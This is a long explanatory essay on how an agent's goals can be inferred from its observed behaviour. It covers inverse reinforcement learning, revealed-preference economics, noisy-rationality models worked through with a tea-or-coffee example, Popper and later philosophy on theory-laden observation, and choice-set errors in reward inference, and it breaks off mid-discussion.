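# Observed behaviour as evidence of what an agent values

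## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

To infer a goal from behaviour is to reason backwards from what an agent does to what it wants. People do this constantly and mostly without noticing, as when they see a cat at the door and conclude that it wants to go out. Economists and computer scientists have developed formal methods for doing it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some of the uses: a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist looks at which treatments physicians order, and an engineer records expert pilots flying a helicopter. The data are always a log of situations, the actions somebody took in them, and what happened next. The researcher wants to find out what each action was worth to the person who took it, which is not in the log.

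Inferring a goal from recorded behaviour is useful mainly because the goal carries over to situations that nobody has recorded. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it much. Past sales are therefore a poor guide to how Danes would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences from the choices they made under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These conclusions depend on the inferred preferences being roughly right, and there is no direct record of Danes' preferences to check them against.

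### Two senses of ground truth

Ground truth is a record that people treat as correct without further argument and use to check their inferences. Behaviour looks like a good candidate because actions can be observed, but the term "ground truth" covers two quite different demands.

One demand is for a foundation of facts that an observer can establish without any theory. Economists who study consumers have long sought something like this. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes how they began in the 1870s with feelings of pleasure and pain, moved in the 1930s and 1940s to bare rankings of better and worse, and then tried to work from choices alone, without mental states. They made each move partly to get closer to what they could observe, but on Hands's account they never agreed on exactly what was observable in any of these versions. Philosophers of science since Popper have in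 any case doubted that observation is ever free of theory.

The other demand is for a label, the recorded answer against which a programmer scores a method. This is much easier to meet, because a label only has to be the answer everyone has agreed to count as right. Someone who wants a program to copy an expert can train it on pairs of situation and action, then count how often it picks the expert's action. Rawat and Rust note that this sort of copying doesn't require assuming that the expert's actions were optimal.

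Recorded actions are good labels for predictions of actions, but they are easily mistaken for labels for goals. In the largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to recover how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is decent evidence about routes but weaker evidence about the trade-offs, because trip logs don't record travellers' true weighting of safety against scenery, so the fitted weighting can't be compared with it.

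How closely inferred preferences need to match the demonstrator's real ones depends on what they are used for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the aim is imitation, the two need not match so long as the inferred preferences help with the imitation. They do need to match if the aim is to learn what the demonstrator wants.

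### The formal problem

Most of the technical literature states the problem using a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent acting step by step in an uncertain world. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

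The reward function R represents what the agent values by giving a numerical score to each combination of state and action. In Skalse and Abate's version, the score can also depend on the state that follows. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so a sequence of events is worth R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It represents the agent's behaviour in idealised form, because an observer usually has only a finite run of states and actions and must estimate the policy from that.

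A sensible agent considers the later consequences of an action as well as its immediate reward. The theory therefore uses Q(s,a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a woman enjoys coffee more than tea, with scores of 1 and 0, but an evening coffee causes a bad night worth −2 at the next step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Then Q is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 for coffee and 0 for tea. She chooses tea, and an observer who ignored the bad night would wrongly conclude that she enjoys tea more than coffee.

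The remaining ingredient is a choice model, an assumption about how an agent turns what it values and believes into actions. (Skalse and Abate call it a behavioural model, and some other papers a planner.) On the simplest choice model the agent always takes an action with the highest Q. People plainly don't, since they make mistakes and have limited information and limited powers of thought. Many researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely:

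P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for all available actions turns the weights into probabilities. The positive number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β near zero, the agent chooses almost at random, and with a large β, it almost always picks the action that best serves its goals. Every action has a probability above zero, so under this model no single action can rule out a hypothesis about the agent's goals.

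### One cup of tea

A woman chooses tea when offered tea or coffee. If we ignore the bad nights and treat this as a single choice with no later consequences, Q is the reward. An observer considers two hypotheses, that she prefers tea by one unit of reward and that she prefers coffee by one unit, and gives each a probability of one half before seeing her choice.

Under noisy rationality, she takes tea with probability e^β / (e^β + 1) if she prefers tea and 1 / (e^β + 1) if she prefers coffee. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Because the priors are equal here, the posterior probability that she prefers tea is also e^β / (e^β + 1).

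With β = 3 the probability is 0.953, and the observer can be fairly confident. With β = 0.1 it is 0.525, barely above the 0.5 the observer started with. The woman, the cup and the hypotheses are the same in both cases. Only β differs, and the observer had to assume its value without observing it.

More cups of tea strengthen the evidence that she prefers tea, at a rate that also depends on β. If her choices are independent and her tastes don't change, each cup multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by e^β, which is about 20 when β is 3 and about 1.1 when β is 0.1. An observer who assumes β is 0.1 needs thirty cups in a row to become as confident as one who assumes β is 3 is after a single cup. The prior also matters. An observer who began by thinking a preference for coffee nine times as likely would, after one cup of tea, put the probability that she prefers tea at 0.69 with β = 3 and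 at 0.11 with β = 0.1.

Kang sets out two accounts of the noise in an agent's choices. In the one economists use, the agent always chooses what is best for her at that moment, but a passing influence that the observer cannot see, such as her mood, shifts the value of each option. In the machine-learning account, the agent values some randomness in her choices as well as the reward, so she randomises. Kang proves that with matching scales the two accounts give identical choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell them apart however much behaviour is recorded. Even with β = 3, the woman who prefers tea takes coffee about one time in twenty. That coffee may be a slip or exactly what she wanted that morning, and the difference matters to someone who plans to order drinks for her.

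### Where the idea came from

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists define preference in terms of choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). The term "revealed preference" appeared in the title of his 1948 paper on consumption theory. The core requirement is that choices be consistent, so a person who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. Hands (2014) stresses in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that the idea grew into a broad programme, with several sharply different theories under the same name.

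Whether we have to infer people's preferences from their choices depends on what a preference is. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) distinguishes behaviourism, on which preferences merely redescribe what people do, from mentalism, on which they are real phenomena of the same standing as electrons in physics. For a strict behaviourist, the pattern of choices is the preference, so the question of whether choices are good evidence of preferences hardly comes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to this view. People seem to have preferences between things they can't choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. A student's choice of degree also depends on what she believes the degree will lead to, so her wants alone do not explain it. The encyclopedia adds that economists have largely not followed Samuelson's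 radical behaviourist proposal. Dietrich and List defend mentalism. If they are right, getting from choices to preferences is a real inference, and it can go wrong.

Stuart Russell posed the computer science version of the problem in 1998, sixty years after Samuelson's version, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and gave three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the entire policy and one for the more realistic observer who has only a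 finite set of recorded runs. They acknowledged from the outset that many reward functions fit the same policy.

By then, economists had been estimating models of sequential choice for years, calling them dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust find that the two fields developed much the same mathematics independently, economists mostly to predict the effects of policy changes and machine-learning researchers mostly to train agents.

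### Human behaviour as source and as template

Work on AI uses human behaviour in two roles. The first is as the source from which a machine learns what people value. Writing a reward function by hand is hard even for simple tasks; Rawat and Rust cite cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, examples from Christiano and colleagues (2017). In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made learning the reward function part of the machine's task. They defined a formal game in which a human and a robot both earn reward according to the human's reward function, but the robot does not know that function at the start. A wrong inference has practical consequences because the machine acts on the goal it has inferred.

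People also interpret machines the way they interpret each other. When a chess program gives up its queen and wins, spectators are apt to describe a plan and a wish to attack, as they would for a human player. Between people, such inferences draw on shared experience. Someone who sees a stranger reach for a glass of water has felt thirst and knows the usual ways of fumbling a glass. But nothing guarantees that a program's wants or mistakes resemble ours.

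Philosophers disagree about whether a machine has preferences to infer from its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists hold that machines, like plants and institutions, are agents that lack preferences in the sense of states of mind, although an observer may still be able to interpret their behaviour as choice. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays, would say a machine has preferences to the extent that the best theory of its behaviour requires them.

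### Where the inference can fail

The tea example shows most of the ways this inference can fail. The observer may be wrong that the cup held tea or that she took it. The observer may also be wrong to call this a choice of tea over coffee, since she may not have known about the coffee or her host may have handed her the cup. Even if she did choose tea, several goals could explain it. She may like the taste, want to sleep tonight, or want to leave the last of the coffee for someone else. She may also have no settled preference.

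The observer must also assume something about how well she chooses, and changing β alone moved the answer from 0.95 to 0.52. Better psychology can improve the choice model, but Skalse and Abate do not expect any model of human choice to be entirely accurate, except possibly in very narrow domains. The observer can test the result by watching her again or asking her, but either way gets more behaviour to interpret.

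## How observation depends on theory: Popper and after

An observer who reports only that a woman is drinking tea, and not that she likes it, is still making assumptions, for instance that brown liquid from a teapot is tea. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that every observation report involves assumptions of this kind, and he thought that science could do without reports that are beyond doubt. Later philosophers have debated how theory affects observation and how much harm it does.

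### What a test rests on

In the early 1930s several philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap, held that science rests on reports of immediate experience, which they called protocol sentences. In Carnap's early version these reports needed no confirmation. Popper objected that even someone who says "Here is a glass of water" claims more than anyone can experience. "Glass" and "water" name things that behave in regular ways, so the speaker is also making a claim about how they would behave in other conditions, which no single observation can settle.

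Popper took the difficulty from Jakob Fries, a German philosopher who published around 1830. If we accept no statement without justification, and only other statements can justify a statement, then we have to justify those too, and so on without end. Fries escaped this regress by letting perceptual experience justify statements directly, which Popper called psychologism. Popper replied that an experience can lead someone to accept a statement but doesn't justify it. Nobody defends a step in a mathematical proof by reporting a strong feeling of conviction, and he saw no reason to treat conviction about an observation any differently.

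Popper's alternative relies on basic statements. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934), he says that he invented the term because he wanted one that didn't suggest perception, but that others soon used it in the perceptual sense he had wanted to avoid. A basic statement reports that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, and other people must be able to check it. Popper left "observable" undefined, but he said that he could just as well have spoken of the position and movement of ordinary-sized physical bodies. "Her hand closed round the left-hand cup at eight o'clock" is therefore a basic statement, while "She wanted tea" presumably isn't, because it isn't about where any object was.

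Scientists can test a basic statement by deducing further statements from it, and they could continue indefinitely. In practice they stop at statements that are easy to check and they all agree to accept. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict. The jury answers a question of fact that the criminal law has framed, and the judge then reasons from the verdict as if it were true. The verdict may still be false, which is why courts have rules for quashing verdicts.

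Popper thought this made Fries's three options harmless. Accepted statements are dogmas only until somebody wants to test them further. The regress is infinite in principle, but nobody is trying to prove anything by it. Experience prompts the decision to accept a statement but doesn't have to justify it. Popper did think the decision needed rules. Otto Neurath, another Vienna philosopher, had also allowed scientists to delete a protocol sentence that conflicted with the rest of their system, but he gave no rules for doing so. Popper complained that people could then defend any system by deleting what didn't suit them. Popper compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, where the builders stop when the piles can carry the structure for the time being, even though they haven't reached rock.

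Popper's account fits well with ground truth in the sense of a label. A basic statement is much like such a label, except that it can always be questioned again. Popper argues against a more ambitious kind of ground truth, a foundation free of theory.

### Observing needs a question

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes beginning a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He also tells of a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left his notes to the Royal Society to be used as evidence. Popper thought that observations, unlike beetles, aren't worth collecting. To describe anything we have to class it with other things, and things are alike only from some point of view. For example, a hungry animal divides its surroundings into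 what it can eat and what it can't, while a fleeing animal looks for escape routes and hiding places.

Popper extended the point to an imaginary machine that learns regularities from repetition. He had no doubt that someone could build one, but its builders would first have to decide what its world consisted of, which things in it counted as similar, and what sort of law it could discover. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning make the same decisions when they choose the states and actions. If they record car journeys as sequences of roads, then two drives along the same roads count as the same behaviour, even if one driver was late for work and the other was showing a visitor the coast. The record can be accurate and still omit this difference in goals.

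A decision about what to record can also largely determine the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd. A researcher studying orgasm in female stumptail macaques fitted the females with instruments, but used the male's heart rate to trigger the recording. Lloyd pointed out to him that the vast majority of these orgasms happen during sex between females. He said he knew that, but was only interested in the important ones. He assumed that female sexuality is worth studying for what it contributes to reproduction, and his equipment was unlikely to record anything that would make him doubt it.

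### The man who drowns a child and the man who saves one

Popper came to these questions partly through theories of human motive. In 1919 he was helping in the guidance clinics that Alfred Adler had set up for children in working-class Vienna. Adler explained conduct largely by feelings of inferiority. When Popper described a case that didn't seem to fit, Adler immediately explained it the same way, although he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure. Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that this case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

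Popper's example is a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who sacrifices his life trying to save the child. On Freud's theory the murderer suffers from repression and the rescuer has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive into something admirable. On Adler's theory both men feel inferior, so the murderer needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and the rescuer that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. He came to see this as a weakness of the theories, although their admirers considered it a great strength.

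Popper supplied these explanations himself, so they are poor evidence of how Freud or Adler would have handled a real case. He also thought both men had seen some things correctly. But anyone who infers goals from behaviour can make the mistake he describes, whether or not they use psychoanalysis.

The Bayesian reasoning from the tea example shows that if a rescue is as probable on Freud's theory as on Adler's, and so is a murder, then no number of such cases changes the odds between the two theories. The same thing happens in the noisy choice model when β is zero. The woman is then equally likely to take tea whichever drink she prefers, so we learn nothing about her preference by watching her. It also happens when an observer can revise the goal after every action, since some goal will always fit.

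Popper contrasted this with the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly shifted outwards, and the photographs from Arthur Eddington's expedition could have shown no shift. Popper concluded that an observation supports a theory only if the theory could have failed the test, and that testers should agree in advance on what would count as failure. He doubted that psychoanalysts had ever done this. Concepts such as ambivalence make it hard, because they let an analyst treat signs of love and signs of hatred as equally good confirmation. He also suspected that analysts' expectations influenced what their patients told them. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led to the events it foretold. The same effect can occur whenever people know what an observer expects of them.

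Noisy rationality gives every action some probability whatever the agent wants, so it may seem as unfalsifiable as psychoanalysis. Popper's treatment of falsification suggests a way round this, because he didn't think a few stray observations refuted a theory and asked for an effect that others could reproduce. The hypothesis that the woman prefers tea by one unit of reward and that β is 3 predicts that she will take coffee about 5 per cent of the time. In ten independent choices, the probability that she takes it three times or more is only about 1 per cent. If the observer decides beforehand to give up the hypothesis when that happens, her behaviour can count against it.

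### What an observer perceives

Philosophers after Popper used the term "theory-laden" for several claims about observation, one of which is that theory affects perception itself. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1958 that seeing is itself theory-laden. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People at first reported ordinary cards, and they needed repeated showings to describe the trick cards correctly. On Kuhn's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, scientists with conflicting theories would have different visual experiences of the same thing. Joseph Priestley thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier thought that burning was oxidation, so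 on this view they would have seen different things in the same experiment.

The card experiment doesn't establish that much. Siegel and Silins point out in *Theory Dependence and Observation* that people may have misreported cards that looked to them as they really were. They distinguish how things look to a person from what the person believes after looking, and they use the Müller-Lyer illusion to show that the two can differ. In this illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to people who have measured them.

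Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), argued that perceptual processes are largely insulated from our other beliefs, as they seem to be in this illusion. Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that perception is too plastic to give us theory-neutral observation. According to Siegel and Silins, psychologists still disagree sharply about whether expectations can influence the early stages of vision. But psychologists agree that expectations influence perceptual belief and some kinds of attention.

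That common ground is enough to create a problem for anyone inferring goals from behaviour, even if Fodor was right. If we see that someone reached for the tea on purpose, this is surely a perceptual belief, not an insulated experience like the look of a line. Insulated experience can also be mistaken. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal after we have measured them and correctly believe they are equal.

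Expectations don't fully determine what people see. Siegel and Silins mention guests of honour who notice the crowd at their own surprise party. They also describe the transit of Venus in 1874, when astronomers timed the planet's passage across the sun. The observers had trained hard on models to recognise a "black drop", a distortion in which the image of Venus stretches across the sun's face, but most of them didn't see it during the transit.

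Scientists can also detect when observers' expectations influence their reports. In the early twentieth century, Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes and reported particles coming from silicon and other elements that Ernest Rutherford's laboratory had found to emit none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and ran the apparatus while the assistants watched. Without telling them, he alternated between normal operation and a condition in which no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both, which discredited the data. Researchers who employ people to label behaviour as helpful or hostile could run a similar check by including recordings known not to contain that behaviour.

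Another remedy is to remove the human observer. Feyerabend imagined testing a theory against the output of measuring equipment, with no human perception involved, and thought the test would be just as good. A camera or keystroke log can record behaviour without an observer's biased perception, but somebody still has to describe what is in the recording.

### What the words of a report mean

Feyerabend and Kuhn also argued that the meaning of observation terms depends on theory. A scientist who thinks of heat as a fluid and one who thinks of it as the motion of particles may both report a temperature, but on this view they mean different things by "temperature". If theory alone determined what such terms mean, observation could hardly settle a dispute between them.

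Priestley and Lavoisier could agree on what they observed even though they explained it with different theories. Priestley showed Lavoisier how to test an unknown gas by running it into a graduated tube over water, adding "nitrous air", and reading the change in the water level. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston, and Lavoisier later took it as a measure of free oxygen but went on reporting the same levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example: a doctor looking at one patient may report red spots, measles symptoms, or measles. Doctors who disagree about the diagnosis can usually agree about the spots.

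People who disagree about motives can retreat in the same way, from "she chose tea over coffee" to "she took the tea", then to "her hand closed round the left-hand cup". An Adlerian and an economist could accept the last of these without conceding anything, but they could no longer learn much from it. The movement of a hand is evidence about a preference only for somebody who accepts a good deal about hands, cups and people, just as a water level is evidence about oxygen only for somebody who accepts some chemistry.

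### What a reading is evidence for

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made the general form of this point in 1906. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he argued that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses and that science contains no crucial experiments. A hypothesis usually yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions may be false. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature relies on a theory of how thermometers respond to heat, and if that theory is false, the reading is unreliable, even if she has never thought about the theory.

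This complicates the test with the ten drinks. Suppose the woman takes coffee four times and the observer, following the rule, rejects the hypothesis. The hypothesis had two parts, that she prefers tea by one unit and that β is 3. If β is 0.5, a woman with the same preference takes coffee about 38 per cent of the time, so we should expect about four coffees out of ten. Her behaviour is evidence against the two parts taken together, and the observer has to decide which one to give up.

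In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem (1954) did allow that comparing theory with fact follows very simple rules in sciences that mathematical theory has not yet entered. He cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who told experimenters to stay away from fixed ideas. This exception does not cover an economist or programmer who describes people with reward functions and values of β, because those descriptions are mathematical. Even everyday observation of behaviour is hardly free of fixed ideas, since anyone who looks for a person's goal already assumes that she has one and that it has something to do with her movements.

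### Evidence that rests on other theories

If a theory guides the choice of evidence and also gives the evidence its meaning, testing looks circular. Peter Kosso replies in *Observation* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that scientists have often made observations that undermined their own theories, which would not happen if theory-laden observation guaranteed success. He suggests that even if every observation depends on some theory, it need not depend on the one it is meant to test. An astronomer who uses a telescope to test a theory of planetary motion relies on optics, which would be the same if the planets moved differently.

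Some of the assumptions in the tea example pass this test easily. We can find out what was in the cup without knowing anything about the woman's tastes. But suppose the observer is convinced that she prefers tea, sees her take coffee on Thursday, and discards the observation as a slip. If that conviction is the only reason for calling it a slip, the observer will discard every coffee, and the record will support a preference for tea whatever she does.

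Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil, did something similar in April 1912. He was satisfied with his apparatus and wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop. After calculating a charge that disagreed with his other results, he wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out, and he never published a reason. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher James Woodward, also gives Millikan's experiment as an example of harmless dependence on theory. Millikan assumed when he designed it that electric charge comes in fixed units, but the apparatus could still have shown that it doesn't, so the harm came from leaving out a result because it disagreed with the others rather than from the assumption.

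Independent theories are not always available. Astronomers who detect gravitational waves from merging black holes interpret the signal with models based on general relativity, in conditions where nobody has tested general relativity extensively by other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by Jamee Elder, describes internal checks that they use to look for errors. They subtract the modelled signal and check whether the remainder looks like noise. They also estimate the properties of the black holes separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal and compare the results. In a 2025 paper, Juliusz Doboszewski and Elder add other strategies, such as weakening an assumption, seeing how much the result changes, and widening the error bars to match.

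The same applies to preferences. An observer of the woman and her tea could report how much the conclusion changes with β, instead of assuming one value without saying so. The observer could also estimate her tastes separately from weekdays and weekends. If the estimates disagree, either her tastes vary or the choice model is wrong. Agreement would be encouraging, but it would not rule out an error that affects both estimates alike.

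### Data and phenomena

James Bogen and Woodward gave a different reply in 1988. They separated data, the individual records that an investigation produces, from phenomena, the stable facts that scientists infer from them. The melting of lead at about 327.5 °C is a phenomenon. Any one thermometer reading is a datum, and its exact value depends on many local causes that no single theory covers. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his numbers were affected by the placing of the electrodes, the slow deterioration of the nerve and the heavy footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside. Bogen and Woodward held that scientists should not expect a theory of nerves to explain all these effects. Similarly, in an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from their work, scientists should not expect a genetic theory of alcohol use disorder to predict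 one patient's score on a particular diagnostic test.

One cup of tea is a datum in this sense. The woman may have chosen it because the tea was nearer or the coffee pot looked empty. If she takes tea in the evening no matter who serves it or how they lay the tray, that pattern is a phenomenon, and a theory of her tastes ought to explain it. To establish the pattern, somebody has to vary the host and the tray and exclude the evenings when the coffee had run out. This work also relies on theory, but mostly on everyday theory about trays and coffee pots, which the observer can check without determining what she wants.

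The comparison with physics holds less well for noise. Light detectors have shot noise, because light arrives as separate photons, and thermal noise, because the circuit is warm. An engineer can tell which is the problem by cooling the detector, which reduces thermal noise but not shot noise. Kang proved that passing moods and deliberate randomising can look identical in records of human choices, so no similar test can rely on those records alone.

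### Theory as what makes a record usable

Philosophers of science now mostly regard theory-ladenness as something scientists need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in January 2026, questions whether theoretical assumptions do any harm if they are correct. A number in a notebook is of little use to a scientist who doesn't know that it is a patient's temperature. On this view, nobody could use a record with no theory attached as evidence for or against anything, so the lack of theory would not make it purer evidence.

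People can also use a record without sharing the theory of those who made it. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses on clay tablets in order to make predictions from them. In 2016 researchers used those records to study why the Earth's day is getting longer. They could do so because they knew enough about how the Babylonians had made the records to replace the old assumptions with new ones. Nora Boyd has argued that scientists should keep this sort of information with their data, so that other people can undo the processing and redo it with better theories. For records of behaviour, this would mean storing what the person could see, what alternatives she had and what she had been told, along with what she did. If a list of purchases or clicks leaves out what else was on the shelf or the screen, researchers can't use a better theory of choice to reinterpret it later.

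According to the entry, a theory does harm when researchers use it in a way that guarantees a result for or against a hypothesis whatever the world is like. By that standard some readings of behaviour are clearly worse than others, although none is free of theory. Adler's diagnosis of a child he had never seen is about as bad as a reading can be, since by Popper's account he would have found inferiority in any child. The observer who promised to give up the tea hypothesis after three coffees in ten is in a much better position, and an independent way to measure β would improve it further. That is difficult to find, because to measure how reliably someone picks what she wants, we would ordinarily compare her choices with her wants, and her wants are what we were trying to find out.

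## How a recorded movement becomes evidence of a choice

To interpret the woman's hand closing round the left-hand cup as a choice of tea over coffee, an observer has to assume that she was helping herself to a drink, that she could have had coffee instead, and that she knew which drink was in each cup. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the observer may infer the wrong preference, even if they are right about how reliably she chooses.

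### What she was doing

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into a house's tank after somebody has poisoned the supply. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people indoors. Anscombe holds that these are four descriptions of one action. Only some of them show what he wants, and her test is to ask him why he is doing it. If he truthfully replies that he didn't know he was doing that, the action is not intentional under that description. A man who doesn't know about the poison is therefore filling the tank intentionally but not intentionally poisoning anyone, even though his arm moves exactly as a murderer's would.

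The man's alternatives also depend on how the observer describes his movement. If he was filling a tank, he could have rested instead, and if he was poisoning a household, he could have spared it. An observer has to decide what the man was doing before comparing it with what else he might have done.

Some movements aren't actions. In *Agency* (1971), Donald Davidson describes three ways a man might spill his coffee. He may mean to spill the coffee, he may mean to spill what is in his cup but think it is tea, or somebody may jog his arm. Davidson counts him as the agent in the first two cases, because he meant to do what he did under some description. A video of coffee spreading across a table could look the same in all three.

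The mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning treats every recorded action as the agent's choice, so it would treat spilling coffee as a choice even if someone had bumped the agent's arm. Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but it doesn't solve this problem because it assumes a mistake is less likely the more the agent would lose by it. The chance of being bumped doesn't depend on how much the agent wanted the coffee.

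### What she could have had instead

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen considers a guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl because taking it would be rude, but who would have taken one if there had been two. This seems to break Samuelson's consistency requirement. The guest chooses nothing over an apple when the bowl holds one apple, but an apple over nothing when it holds two, so no ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices.

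The inconsistency disappears if we include the guest's manners in the description. He prefers taking an apple and leaving one to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. Sen also describes someone who would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor has learned something about the host from the longer list of options. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims or values.

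Manners can hide a preference even when nobody's choices look inconsistent. Sen's earlier paper, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. An economist who inferred preferences directly from choices would have to agree with the second boy, even if the first would have taken the smaller apple only out of politeness.

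However, redescribing the options can leave the consistency requirement with nothing to exclude. If the description of each option includes everything else on offer, no option ever appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict. Popper made the same complaint about Adler's theory, that it excluded nothing. To limit redescription, John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness would surely qualify, and the apple's position in the bowl presumably wouldn't. But this is a normative assumption, and we can't check it by watching people take apples.

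Sen's guest and an onlooker at least agree about what is in the bowl. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when an observer is wrong about the options themselves. They write the noisy choice model with the set of options, C, made explicit:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here c is what the person chose, θ is a hypothesis about what she values, r gives the reward of each option under that hypothesis, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. An option she never had still adds to the sum if the observer thinks she had it. Suppose the woman's host had run out of coffee. She was then certain to take tea whichever drink she prefers, so an observer who began with a probability of 0.5 that she prefers tea should keep it at 0.5. If that observer thinks there was coffee and assumes that β is 3, the observer will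 raise the probability to 0.953.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating routes across a grid with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one set, and a simulated robot inferred her values while mistakenly assuming that she had picked it from another. The researchers then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did, by her real values, than it would have done if it had known the real set. Median regret was zero for every kind of error they tried, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did.

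Mean regret, however, was 2.059 when the best route existed only in the robot's imagined set and the person also had routes the robot hadn't thought of. It was 0.228 when the robot knew of all her routes but also imagined a better one, and −0.001 when the two sets partly overlapped and she did have the best route. A few runs with very high regret account for much of the 2.059, since the worst of the 24 runs had a regret of 24.7. Such high regret can occur when the person chooses the best of a bad set of routes. In one example, she has two poor routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot imagines that she could have taken shorter routes with even less lava, so hers looks like the worst available. It concludes that she prefers long routes and lava, when in fact she dislikes both.

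Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors about the options do no harm on average if the person would have made the same choice from the assumed options as from the real ones, and each error is as likely as its reverse. They tentatively advise designers to assume that people have many options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But their opening example shows that this assumption can also mislead. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more in it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A shorter list of options would have been more accurate here. The simulated people mostly had randomly chosen options, so the experiments don't measure how often real shoppers would mislead a robot in this way.

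### One act, many pairs of belief and desire

Even with a correct list of options, an observer may not know what the person expected from each. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he tried anyway. If he was carrying a book due back the next day, he may have known the library was closed and been heading for the returns box.

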